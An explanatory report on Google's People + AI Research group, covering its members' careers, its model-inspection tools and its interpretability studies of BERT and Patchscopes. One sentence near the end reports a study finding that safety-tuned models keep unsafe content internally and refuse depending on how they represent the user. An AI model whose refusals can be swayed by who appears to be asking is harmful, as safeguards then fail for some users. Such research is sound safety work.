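# The researchers of Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR)

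## Who did PAIR's research, and where do they work now?

People + AI Research, or PAIR, is a group at Google that studies how people understand and use machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers, engineers and designers work together. Google PAIR's *We are Designers* lists the group's research papers, open-source software, a guide to good practice in AI design, interactive essays, and a podcast in which a writer and a software engineer build competing tic-tac-toe programs.

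### From Google Brain to Google DeepMind

Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas announced PAIR on July 10, 2017. Both were senior scientists at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team at the time. 9to5Google reported that PAIR had 12 full-time staff, who were to work with product groups across the company.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2017), in *PAIR*, divided the research by the people it was meant to serve. Engineers needed better ways to build machine learning systems and understand what they had built. Professionals such as doctors, farmers and musicians were starting to use AI, and PAIR would ask how it could help them in their work. For everyday users, PAIR would ask whether the technology could include everyone. Wattenberg and Viégas also suggested treating AI as a material to design with, as designers had once turned advances in computer graphics into new kinds of interface.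 PAIR's first release, on the day of the announcement, was Facets, a pair of programs that let engineers inspect the data a model learns from. Wattenberg and Viégas reasoned that machine learning engineers have to debug their data as well as their code.

Jess Holbrook may be PAIR's third founder. The University of Washington's *UX Speaker Series*, a notice for a talk in March 2026, calls him "a founder and lead" of the group. Design Meets AI's *AI as a Senior Hire, Not an Intern* says he started PAIR with Wattenberg and Viégas after becoming the first user-experience (UX) researcher in Google's machine intelligence group. Holbrook himself is probably the source of both accounts. The 2017 announcement doesn't contradict them, although only Wattenberg and Viégas signed it.

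PAIR has since moved within Google. By May 2023 it was part of the Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology team in Google Research, and Lucas Dixon and Michael Terry co-led PAIR (Dixon and Terry, 2023, *Responsible AI at Google Research*). Meredith Ringel Morris, now a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, had also held the title of director of People + AI Research in the responsible AI organisation, according to Stanford HAI's *Meredith Ringel Morris*.

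PAIR is now part of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Google Research's staff profile of Asma Ghandeharioun describes her as a senior research scientist with the PAIR team there. Her résumé dates her move from Google Research to Google DeepMind to May 2024. The team most likely moved that spring too, although this inference relies on one person's date.

### Four terms

The group's research subject changed, as did its location. The 2017 announcement does not contain the phrase "language model". Six years later, Dixon and Terry devoted much of their review to language models and image generators, and most of what the members have published since is about language models.

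A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text or a missing one. The model writes a paragraph by predicting one piece, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Chatbots such as Bard, which Google released in 2023, run on language models.

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model to tell it what to do. Anyone who can write a request can write a prompt, which is why the human side of the technology suddenly involved so many more people. Dixon and Terry still saw a similarity to software engineering, and said that people who write prompts are "essentially programming without using a programming language". As with code, a long prompt is hard to read, and a small change to it can have unexpected effects.

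A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer encodes every word or fragment of a word as a long list of numbers, called a vector. Researchers call this vector a hidden representation because users see only the input and output text. The vector for a word changes from layer to layer as the model adds information from the surrounding words. One of Ghandeharioun's papers, summarised on her Google profile, gives an example. A model is told that John is going fishing and walks over to the bank, and is then asked whether he can make an ATM transaction there. If the vector for "bank" does not yet encode the riverside sense when the model uses it to answer, the model may wrongly answer yes.

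Interpretability is research into why a model produces the output it does, often by examining its internal workings. It is a field of its own because nobody writes the numbers inside a model by hand, so an engineer can read every line of the code that runs a language model and still not know why the model took John for a bank customer.

### The eleven people

Eleven past and present members produced much of PAIR's work. The table groups them by what they mainly do.

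| Person | Kind of work | Best-known work |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Terry | Human-computer interaction; co-lead of PAIR | AI Chains, a way of splitting a task into linked prompts |
| Carrie Cai | Human-computer interaction | AI Chains, with Terry |
| Jess Holbrook | User-experience research; founder and lead | The *People + AI Guidebook*, advice for product teams |
| James Wexler | Visualization engineering | The What-If Tool, for testing how a model responds to changed inputs |
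| Andy Coenen | Visualization engineering | The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), for examining language models |
| Ann Yuan | Visualization engineering | Wordcraft, a story editor with a language model inside |
| Emily Reif | Visualization engineering | Tools for exploring text data, most recently GROVE |
| Adam Pearce | Visualization engineering | AI Explorables, PAIR's interactive essays |
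| Mahima Pushkarna | Design | Data Cards, structured summaries of datasets |
| Tolga Bolukbasi | Interpretability | Attribution, which traces an output to parts of the input or of the training data |
| Asma Ghandeharioun | Interpretability | Patchscopes, which use a language model to put hidden representations into words |

The divisions are loose. At least five of the eleven (Wexler, Coenen, Yuan, Bolukbasi and Pushkarna) co-wrote the 2020 paper on LIT. Terry, Cai, Wexler and Pushkarna all worked on ConstitutionMaker, a 2024 tool that turns a user's complaints about a chatbot into rules for it. Terry, whose field is human-computer interaction, also wrote papers with Bolukbasi in 2019 and 2021 on which parts of an image contribute to a model's prediction, according to ML Anthology's *Terry, Michael*.

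### Three who left Google

Holbrook, who holds a doctorate in psychology from the University of Oregon, left Google for Meta, where he was director of UX research for generative AI and responsible AI. By March 2026 he was head of UX research at Microsoft AI, according to the University of Washington's notice. He probably moved to Meta in 2022 or later, since Google Research's page on Carrie Jun Cai lists him as a co-author of a 2022 workshop paper. He continued to use the founders' idea of AI as a design material. At a conference in Honolulu, about a year before Design Meets AI interviewed him, he described a set of basic moves for designing with AI "as a material", including remixing and what he called semantic resizing.

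Adam Pearce specialised at PAIR in interactive essays, in which the reader drags a slider or clicks on a chart and watches a model change. One of these essays, *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce and Ghandeharioun, 2023), explains grokking, in which a small model suddenly shifts, late in training, from memorising its examples to following a general rule. Pearce linked to the essay's code on the forum LessWrong with the comment "Lots of custom d3", referring to a programming library for web graphics.

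Adam Pearce, a former PAIR member, almost certainly went on to work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The identification rests on the name and the similar work, not on a biography that covers both jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) list an Adam Pearce at Anthropic as one of eight core contributors to their work on circuit tracing, a method for following the steps between a model's input and its output. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, is stronger evidence because it credits Pearce with the same kind of work as at PAIR. Pearce and Brian Chen made the browser in which readers explore what the researchers found inside the model. Pearce also made an interactive map of those findings and, with Craig Citro, built the software that renders the paper. The latest firm date for Pearce at Anthropic is March 2025.

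Reif was a software engineer at PAIR and made tools for "researchers, students, laypeople and other end users", in the words of her Google Research profile, *Emily Reif*. These tools included the Embedding Projector, which displays vectors as points in space, and SMILY, which is for pathologists. Her latest dated Google publication is from 2024. By April 2026 she was at the University of Washington, the affiliation given in *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond One Output* presents GROVE, a program that draws many answers to the same prompt as paths through a single graph. Reif had already worked on a related tool at Google in 2023, LinguisticLens, which shows how repetitive the texts in a machine-written dataset are.

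### Those at Google, or last documented there

Ghandeharioun has the best-documented career of the eleven. Her *CV Résumé* lists a degree in computer engineering from Sharif University of Technology in 2014, seven years at the MIT Media Lab, and two internships at Google Research, in 2018 and in the winter of 2019–20. She joined Google Research as a research scientist in September 2021, three months after leaving MIT, and lists her post at Google DeepMind as current.

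Bolukbasi's current employer is less clear. According to an undated personal page, Bolukbasi is a senior researcher and software engineer on the PAIR team "in Google Research", working from Boston on the interpretability of large language models and of models that also handle images. Bolukbasi previously completed a doctorate at Boston University, partly on bias in language models. The reference to Google Research suggests that the page predates PAIR's move to Google DeepMind, which would now be Bolukbasi's employer if Bolukbasi stayed with the team.

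For five others, the latest evidence predates 2026. Before joining Google, Terry was an associate professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada and co-founded its human-computer interaction laboratory with Ed Lank. A 2024 conference biography, VL/HCC's *Michael Terry*, still described Terry as co-lead of PAIR and Cai's research partner. Google Research's *Michael Terry* lists a 2025 paper on Gensors, a system that lets people describe in ordinary language what a camera should watch for. Terry also co-wrote, with 20 others, a position paper on human-AI alignment at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference.

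Cai defended a doctoral thesis at MIT in April 2017 and started at Google as a research scientist that October, three months after PAIR's launch, according to MIT CSAIL. Cai's research at MIT was on "wait-learning," software that fills idle moments with a few seconds of practice at a skill the user wants to learn. Cai worked on Gensors too, so 2025 is the last documented year at Google for both partners.

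Wexler's and Pushkarna's latest dated Google papers are from 2024. Research like PAIR's can take a lot of ordinary engineering, as Wexler's publication list in Google Research's *James Wexler* shows. In 2019 Wexler helped build the Bach Doodle, a web page where visitors wrote a melody and a model supplied the harmony. The first version that ran in a browser needed more than 40 seconds to harmonize two measures. The team cut this to 2 seconds by redesigning the model's calculations and storing its numbers less precisely. It also measured the speed of each visitor's device and sent the work to Google's servers when the device was too slow. The page received more than 50 million requests in three days.

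Pushkarna, a UX designer, studied design in Bangalore, then information design and data visualization at Northeastern University in Boston. In Google Research's *Mahima Pushkarna*, she describes her work as a mix of interface design, visual design, strategy and research, and mentions helping doctors diagnose cancer with AI.

Yuan's career is the hardest to trace. Yuan's last dated work with Google colleagues is a 2022 paper, written with Coenen and Pushkarna, on an email editor for adults with dyslexia. *PromptCanvas*, a 2025 study of AI tools for creative writing, cites the Wordcraft paper, which Yuan wrote with Coenen, Reif and Daphne Ippolito.

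### Coenen and Isometric NYC

Andy Coenen was at Google DeepMind in early 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Software engineer creates classic SimCity-style map of NYC*. The article is about Isometric NYC, an enormous interactive map he published on January 22. It shows New York from above and at an angle, in the blocky pixel art of 1990s computer games. He got the idea on a thirteenth-floor balcony of Google's New York office, according to Laughing Squid's *An Interactive Isometric Pixel Art Map of New York City*. He had grown up playing SimCity 2000 and Rollercoaster Tycoon and wondered how the view would look in their style. FlowingData's *isometric new york pixel art* (2026) reprints a passage in which he also calls the map an excuse to push the newest image generators and coding agents to their limits.

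Coenen first planned to cut satellite imagery of the city into tiles and have Nano Banana, Google's image generator, redraw them one at a time. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on request, produced the software. "I didn't write a single line of code," he wrote in his announcement. The project took him a few weeks.

PC Gamer's writer was delighted by the map and then "deeply conflicted" about it, because pixel artists have traditionally placed every dot by hand. The writer also acknowledged that the map took far more work than a handful of prompts. Coenen argued that AI will be good for people in creative work. One engineer's map can't settle that, but it does show how far the tools had advanced since he and Yuan built Wordcraft. Wordcraft used a language model to help a writer with a story, but the engineers still wrote the editor themselves.

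## What did they build for inspecting models and data?

Mahima Pushkarna, James Wexler and their colleague Jimbo Wilson built PAIR's first release, a data inspection tool called Facets, as Wexler noted in *Facets* (2017). Facets Overview summarises each feature, or column of the data, such as age or income, and Facets Dive lets users explore individual records, according to Google Research's *Facets*. An engineer could use Facets to see that a column was mostly zeros, but not to see how a model used that column.

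### The What-If Tool

The What-If Tool showed a trained model alongside the data. Before its launch in 2018, testing a hypothetical often meant writing one-off code for each model, which made it hard for non-programmers to take part, according to Google Research's *The What-If Tool*. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it on two models that use US census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One was a neural network and the other was a simple linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, and they gave different predictions for one person in particular.

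The user clicks on that person's dot, changes a value and reruns the model. Raising the person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 increased the neural network's score for high income from 0.336 to 0.991, which flipped its prediction.

The tool can also find the most similar person in the data for whom the model makes the opposite prediction, which Wexler and colleagues call a counterfactual. To measure similarity, the tool takes the difference between two people on each numeric feature and divides it by that feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. For a category such as occupation, a match counts as zero and a mismatch as the probability that two random records share a value. By default, the tool adds these distances together. The nearest counterfactual to the census record was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. This was odd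 because raising the capital gains had also produced a high-income prediction.

The tool makes a partial dependence plot by rerunning the model at ten evenly spaced values of one feature, with the others held fixed, and drawing the scores as a line. The plot for capital gains showed that the network had learned to treat small gains as a sign of low income and large ones as a sign of high income. A gain of zero was weak evidence either way, since 90% of the records had that value.

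The tool lets the user set a different threshold for each group when turning scores into decisions. It can also search for thresholds that satisfy a chosen definition of fairness, or that reflect how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

### A loan example

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank's model scores applications from 0 to 1, and the bank lends at 0.5 or above. An applicant with an income of $40,000, debts of $15,000 and a rented home scores 0.42. The standard deviation is $20,000 for income and $10,000 for debt, and two randomly chosen applicants have the same housing status half the time.

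One approved applicant earns $44,000, owes $12,000 and also rents. The distance is 4,000/20,000 + 3,000/10,000 + 0 = 0.5. Another approved applicant earns $40,000, owes $14,000 and owns a home, so the distance is 0 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The tool would therefore pick the first applicant as the counterfactual. The user could copy that applicant's figures into the rejected application one at a time. Changing the income raises the score to 0.47, still a refusal, and changing the debt as well raises it to 0.53.

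Now take two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 60 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 40 would.

| Rule | Group | Threshold | Loans approved | Repaid | Defaulted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | A | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| One threshold | B | 0.5 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 80 |
| Equal approval rates | A | 0.6 | 45 | 41 | 4 | 77 |
| Equal approval rates | B | 0.4 | 45 | 31 | 14 | 77 |

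With the same threshold for both groups, the model is equally accurate for each, but group A gets twice as many loans. Demographic parity, the rule that groups should have similar approval rates, removes that gap, but nine people in group A who would have repaid no longer get a loan, and nine of the 15 extra loans in group B end in default.

Equal opportunity is a rival rule that considers only the people who would repay. With one threshold, about 83% of them get a loan in group A and 63% in group B. Under equal approval rates the figures are 68% and 78%, so the disadvantage has changed sides, and thresholds somewhere in between would even it out. (Wexler and colleagues word this rule differently, as equal correctness among the people the model approves. That is a different quantity from the one in the 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues that they cite.)

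### What users found with it

In one of three cases that Wexler and colleagues report, a researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 records into the tool to study a model already in production. The researcher had expected one feature to matter, but its partial dependence plot was flat for every record. A bug had been keeping that feature from reaching the model in live use for some time.

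A software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a patient's future reading on a health measure from an earlier one. The older version's predictions were almost always higher. The code that prepared its data had swapped the first and last measurements, so that version had learned to predict the earlier reading from the later one. The mistake had not shown up in error rates because the same code had prepared the test data.

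In the third case, students at MIT took records of more than 150,000 stop-and-frisk encounters by Boston police and trained a linear classifier to predict whether officers searched or frisked the person. They expected age, gender and race to matter, and all three did. But for many encounters the nearest counterfactual differed only in its date and time and the officer's ID number, and the students concluded that the officer was the most important input. This result describes the classifier's predictions, which may not reflect how the police made decisions. An ID number can also stand in for things missing from the records, such as an officer's assignment.

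The tool's makers chose these success stories, which include no comparison with other methods. The stories are still good evidence that the tool can expose bugs that don't show up in accuracy figures. The team had also hoped to serve journalists, activists and civil society groups, but users need a trained model and a dataset to begin, so the audience turned out to be mostly technical.

### LIT and language models

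*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduced LIT, which keeps the What-If Tool's editing and group comparisons and adds views of a model's internal workings, which the earlier tool doesn't show. A salience map shades each word by its estimated influence on the prediction. Another view plots hidden representations as points in space, with similar sentence vectors close together. A sentence has no field that a user can raise or lower, like income on a loan application, but LIT can generate altered sentences, for instance by swapping "great" for "terrible" or by translating a sentence into another language and back.

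One of the published case studies tests whether a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative can handle negation. Tenney and colleagues searched for the word "not" and found 56 reviews, all of which the model had labelled correctly. They then picked a negative one, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience map, which only estimates which words influenced the prediction, highlighted "not" and "ultimate". To check this estimate, they edited the review. When they deleted "not", the prediction became strongly positive. When they restored "not" and changed "ultimate" to "worst", the prediction was mildly positive, as it should be.

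LIT's group comparisons revealed a worse fault in a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. Each test sentence mentioned a worker and another person, such as a technician and a customer. The model correctly linked male pronouns to the worker 83% of the time, but female pronouns only 37.5% of the time, in occupations where women hold fewer than a quarter of the jobs.

LIT gradually took over the work of PAIR's earlier tools. According to PAIR's *Releases*, version 0.4 added partial dependence plots and separate thresholds for groups, and version 0.5 added a view inspired by Facets Dive. By then the tool also handled images and tables, and PAIR changed the L in its name from "Language" to "Learning". Version 1.1 added salience maps for model-generated text, which show how much each earlier word, sentence or paragraph influenced the output. An engineer can use them to find the part of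 a prompt that caused a bad answer.

### Data Cards

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) proposed a standard way to record what only a dataset's makers know. For example, software can count the labels that read "unknown" but can't explain why they do. A Data Card is a structured summary of a dataset's origin, content, intended use and limits. The template covers 31 themes, including who paid for the data, how people labelled it, its known biases and its unsafe uses.

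The card is a grid in which answers become more detailed from left to right. Each topic has questions at three depths, which Pushkarna and colleagues call telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. For sensitive personal attributes, the telescope is a checklist of those in the data, such as race, gender or age, which someone searching hundreds of cards can use as a filter. The periscope is the question of whether the makers collected each attribute deliberately or whether it can only be inferred, which helps an engineer judge if the dataset fits a task. The microscope is the question of why they included the attribute and how that might affect use. A reviewer weighing the risks needs this last answer most, but it is the hardest to write because the makers have often never put their reasons into words.

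Pushkarna and colleagues spent two years on the design and made 22 cards with 12 teams at Google. Writing a card sometimes exposed problems in the dataset. One team had labelled people in photographs by apparent age, and its card showed that nearly 40% of those labels were "unknown". Reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable. The discussion revealed that the cause was the size of the people in the pictures, as 30% of the boxes drawn around them covered less than 1% of the image. The team then added a section on box sizes to the card.

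Teams tended to copy a finished card for a similar dataset, including its errors, instead of starting from the template. They deleted questions that seemed irrelevant and wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. Reviewers wrote comments too vague to act on until Pushkarna and colleagues asked them to rate five qualities, including accountability and usefulness, and to give evidence and next steps with each rating.

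Writing a card is also slow. A team building a translation dataset spent about 20 hours on its card, and then more time rethinking the dataset. Pushkarna and colleagues attribute part of the burden to writing the card last, as both teams in their case studies did. They recommend automating the statistics and writing the card while building the dataset. But readers objected to automating the laborious passages, which explain assumptions and reasons.

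The group also made the Data Cards Playbook, a set of workshop activities in which a team agrees on who will read its data cards and what those readers need. It released the method openly and tested it in six areas, including healthcare and geographic data. The Playbook probably helps teams leave out information their readers don't need. It helps much less with upkeep, because someone still has to revise the card whenever the data changes. The workshops also take time to run.

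The evidence that the cards have been adopted comes from their inventors, Pushkarna and colleagues, who report that people at Google began making them without being told to. They also point to "similar constructs" at the US military's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, at the model-sharing site Hugging Face and at GEM, a benchmark for text generation. These show demand for dataset documentation, but not that anyone outside Google uses PAIR's template or keeps its cards current. Pushkarna and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the cards' value will require wider use.

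### Pearce's interactive essays

The AI Explorables are for readers without a model or dataset of their own. Adam Pearce is listed first among the authors on *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (2023), the essay on grokking, and he coded its interactive charts.

One of its examples is a deliberately easy task. A small model is given a string of 30 ones and zeros and must predict whether the first three digits contain an odd number of ones; the other 27 are irrelevant. At first the model gets its training examples right by memorising them, using all 30 digits, and does badly on new strings. Training continues, with a penalty on large weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Much later, accuracy on new strings jumps. The reader can watch the weights attached to the 27 irrelevant digits shrink towards zero as this happens.

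The format works well here because the reader sees the accuracy curve and its cause together. The essay then covers a harder task, addition in which the numbers wrap round as on a clock face. The model's weights settle into repeating waves. Both models are tiny, and we can learn little from either task about how often large language models memorise.

### From LLM Comparator to GROVE

Most of these methods assume that a prediction is right or wrong, but a request such as "write an email to my landlord" has no single correct answer to check a chatbot's response against. Developers therefore often give the same prompts to a new model and an old one and have another language model judge which answer is better. The result is a single number, such as a 56% win rate. Developers at Google wanted to know what explained that number, and many were reading the answers in spreadsheets.

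In *LLM Comparator*, Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) built a tool for comparing two language models' answers. It shows when the new model wins by breaking the scores down by type of prompt, such as coding or email. It shows why by using a language model to condense the judge's written reasons into themes, such as "is more concise", and counting how often each theme favours each model. It shows how the answers differ by listing phrases that are common in one model's answers and rare in the other's. Users can also write their own small tests, such as one for bulleted lists.

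More than 400 people at Google used the tool in its first three months, on over 1,000 comparisons. Kahng and colleagues watched six developers work with it. One checked the judge, the language model that picks the winner of each comparison, by hiding its scores and trying to guess them. Another read examples first because the judge is not always right. That caution is sensible because other language models summarise and group the judge's reasons, and an error at any stage can look like a finding. The study had no comparison group, so it shows how people used the tool but not whether they reached better conclusions.

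While LLM Comparator works across many prompts, GROVE, which Reif built after leaving Google, is for examining many answers to one prompt. A single answer can mislead. For example, a model asked to invent a historical figure may offer a plausible "Elara", and only repeated runs show that most of its characters have that name. The 13 researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed already knew they should read many answers but found long lists overwhelming.

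GROVE splits each answer into words and links them in a chain. It then merges words from different answers if they match or are close in meaning and position, so that shared phrases become thick trunks and differences become branches. A reader of the merged graph could follow the start of one answer into the end of another and read a sentence the model never wrote, so GROVE draws every real answer as one continuous line.

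Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list in three studies with crowdworkers.

- In the study of diversity, 47 participants saw two sets of answers and judged which was more varied. The graph raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, and participants strongly preferred it.
- In the study of a single set, 44 participants answered detailed questions about 20 answers, such as which name appeared most often. The list was better by about 6 points.
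- In the study of two prompts, 40 participants compared 20 answers from each, for instance by working out which prompt had produced a given sentence. The list was better by 10 points.

The split makes sense, since a graph shows overall shape and a list preserves the wording. Some participants ran out of time before using both displays, so the accuracy figures cover only 36 people in the diversity study and 26 in the single-set study. The set counted as "more varied" was the one generated at the higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. With small samples, that set may not actually be more varied. Reif and colleagues recommend combining graph and list, as GROVE does, but they did not test the combination. The graph also fails on long, varied texts, such as stories about Seattle, for which it became too tangled to read.

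### Which tools are still maintained

In August 2026, PAIR's GitHub page, where the group publishes its code, listed Facets and LLM Comparator as archived. People can still copy an archived project, but they can no longer contribute changes to it. Facets' code was last updated in May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. LLM Comparator was archived on February 12, 2026, two years after the paper about it, according to the notice on the project.

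The What-If Tool looks abandoned, though it is not archived. Its latest release dates from October 2021, according to RepositoryStats, and a July 2025 copy of Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PAIR-code/what-if-tool committers* shows no code changes in the previous year. The list of tools on PAIR's website, *Tools & Platforms*, doesn't give their maintenance status, so a newcomer could easily start with one that is no longer maintained.

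LIT is the safest choice of the older tools, though its development has slowed. PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* still describes it as "under active development by a small team", but Tenney and colleagues used the same words in 2020. The latest release, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, came out in December 2024. In March 2026, PAIR's GitHub page showed that LIT, the AI Explorables and two other projects were all last updated on February 20. The shared date suggests routine upkeep more than new features. Projects updated in March included Deliberate Lab, a platform for experiments on how groups of people and language models behave together, and Lumi, which helps people read research papers.

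## What did they find inside language models?

LIT can plot a model's hidden representations, but someone still has to work out what the patterns mean. Coenen and Yuan, two of LIT's makers, had started working on that problem a year before the tool came out. With Reif, Pearce and others, they studied BERT, a language model that Google trained to predict missing words and released in 2018.

### Grammar and word senses in BERT

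Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, looked first for grammar. In the sentence "She quickly left home", grammatical links join "left" to each of the other three words. BERT has no list of such links, but its attention heads, which pass information between words, each assign a number to every pair of words. Coenen and colleagues collected these numbers from all the heads and trained a simple linear classifier on them.

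The classifier correctly judged whether a link joined two words 85.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second classifier picked the right type of link out of 30 with 71.9% accuracy, compared with about 12% for always choosing the most common type. It found 97% of the links between prepositions and their objects, but only 8% of the links to adverbial clauses. Because the classifiers are so simple, the grammar must be fairly explicit in the numbers, though this doesn't show that BERT uses it.

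John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had already found grammatical structure in BERT's word vectors. After one linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors roughly matched the number of links between the words in the sentence's parse tree. Hewitt and Manning asked why the distance had to be squared, and Coenen and colleagues gave a geometric explanation.

The four-word sentence shows why ordinary distance cannot always equal the number of links. "Left" is at the centre, and any two of the outer words are two links apart. If distance matched the links, "she" and "quickly" would each be 1 away from "left" and 2 away from each other, which is possible only on a straight line with "left" in the middle. The same goes for "she" and "home". But then "quickly" and "home" would occupy the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

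Squared distance solves this. Give each link its own perpendicular direction, one unit long:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| left | (0, 0, 0) |
| she | (1, 0, 0) |
| quickly | (0, 1, 0) |
| home | (0, 0, 1) |

The squared distance from "left" to "home" is 1, and from "she" to "home" is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. In a bigger tree, a path of *m* links consists of *m* perpendicular steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem its squared length is *m*. A tree of *n* words needs *n* − 1 dimensions. A model wouldn't need an exact axis for each link, because random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

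This explains why squared distance is a natural fit, but not how BERT came to have it. BERT's trees are less regular than the ideal tree, whose links all have the same length. The average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the type of link.

A vector's position also reflects the word's meaning. When Coenen and colleagues plotted the vectors for "die" in 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, three meanings of the word formed separate clusters. Within one cluster, the vectors were roughly ordered by the number of people who died. To measure the effect, the researchers averaged the vectors for each sense of a word in labelled text, then assigned each new use to the sense with the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100. The best earlier system scored 70.1, and always choosing the most common sense scored 64.8.

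Coenen and colleagues suggested that meaning and grammar occupy different parts of the space. A transformation trained to separate word senses could shrink the vectors from 768 numbers to 128 with almost no loss of accuracy. But a random transformation of the same size scored only about 1.7 points lower, so this is weak evidence for a separate region for meaning.

They also found that joining two sentences can shift the model's representation of a word toward the wrong sense. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". The share of words whose final vector was closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.43% to 8.23%.

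### The interpretability illusion

Two years later, five of the eleven people in this report warned against reading too much into such patterns. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons, each of which is one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence. Researchers often interpret a neuron by running many sentences through the model and reading those that give the neuron its highest values.

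The top sentences for neuron 221 differed between datasets. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

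To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. Two annotators checked each set of ten sentences for patterns, without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top tens for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 different ones on average. Random mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons, with patterns in 82% of their top tens.

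Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and similar sentences sit close together, so the ten sentences at the edge of a region tend to share a topic. The direction leading to that edge need not represent the topic, just as "north" doesn't mean mountains or sea, even though Italy's northernmost towns are in the Alps and Egypt's are on the coast. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some were much quicker than others to see a pattern.

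Some patterns did hold across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, but that is still far more than expected by chance. The researchers advise testing an interpretation on several datasets before believing it.

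In 2023 Makelov and colleagues gave the phrase "interpretability illusion" a second use, applying it to methods that alter part of a hidden representation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition would also count good explanations as illusions. Their dispute doesn't affect the BERT result.

### Patchscopes

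Reading top sentences leaves the interpretation to a person. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed that a language model could do it instead. Pearce was a co-author. The method has four steps:

1. Run a first prompt through the model and save the hidden representation of one word at one layer.
2. If necessary, transform that vector to fit the model that will read it. When a model reads its own vectors, this step usually changes nothing.
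3. Start a second run with a different prompt, which contains a placeholder such as "x" and invites the model to describe it.
4. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one. Let the run continue, and read the text that comes out.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B, an open model, the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saved the vector for the last word at successive layers. They then substituted each vector for a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, which listed a few names with short descriptions. With the vectors from layers 1 and 2, the model produced "Country in the United Kingdom". With the vector from layer 5, it described a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and with the one from layer 6, it described Diana herself. The model had apparently combined the words step by step, working backward from "Wales".

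Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tested whether a vector from the middle of a model already contains the word the model will produce next. In all four models tested, Patchscopes recovered that word from layer 10 upwards more often than older methods, which convert the vector directly into a word.

They compared Patchscopes with trained classifiers on 12 tasks about facts related to a subject, such as a country's currency. Patchscopes was significantly better on six and worse on one. On naming a company's CEO, it scored 47.8%, against 5.0% for the classifier. But the test conditions favored Patchscopes, because it was tried at every layer of the second run and counted as correct if any layer gave the right answer, while the classifier made only one prediction. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few to train a classifier on.

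The method can sometimes repair an answer. A model may correctly answer which company created Visual Basic Script and who runs Microsoft, yet fail when a question combines the two. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the vector that probably encoded the intermediate answer, "Microsoft", and inserted it where the second half of the question needed it. Accuracy on 46 questions rose from 19.57% to 50%, counting an answer as correct if any combination of layers produced it. Telling the model to think step by step gave 35.71%, but its response was limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers call their experiment a proof of concept.

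Ghandeharioun also worked on *Who's asking?* (2024), which found that safety-tuned models can retain unsafe content internally and that whether they refuse a request depends partly on how they represent the user.

### Whose knowledge is in the text?

The language model that writes a Patchscope's text has plenty of knowledge of its own. In the Diana example, the saved vector must have carried something like "Princess of Wales", since the second prompt doesn't mention her. But the model could have supplied the rest of the description, including her dates.

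Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this objection in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They gave Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the question, without any hidden representations, on six of the factual tasks used in earlier work. It answered 64% correctly, compared with 38% with Patchscopes. A good score on these tasks therefore can't show that a method reveals anything beyond the input.

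They then invented people and their attributes, trained one model on the biographies, and used a second model without that training to interpret the first one's vectors. The second model's accuracy was zero on every attribute. When they instead trained only the second model on the biographies, Patchscopes gave the "right" answer 24% to 50% of the time, depending on the attribute. A faithful reading would have scored zero, because the first model had never been trained on these facts. Both results suggest that the vector carries the person's name and the second model supplies the attributes.

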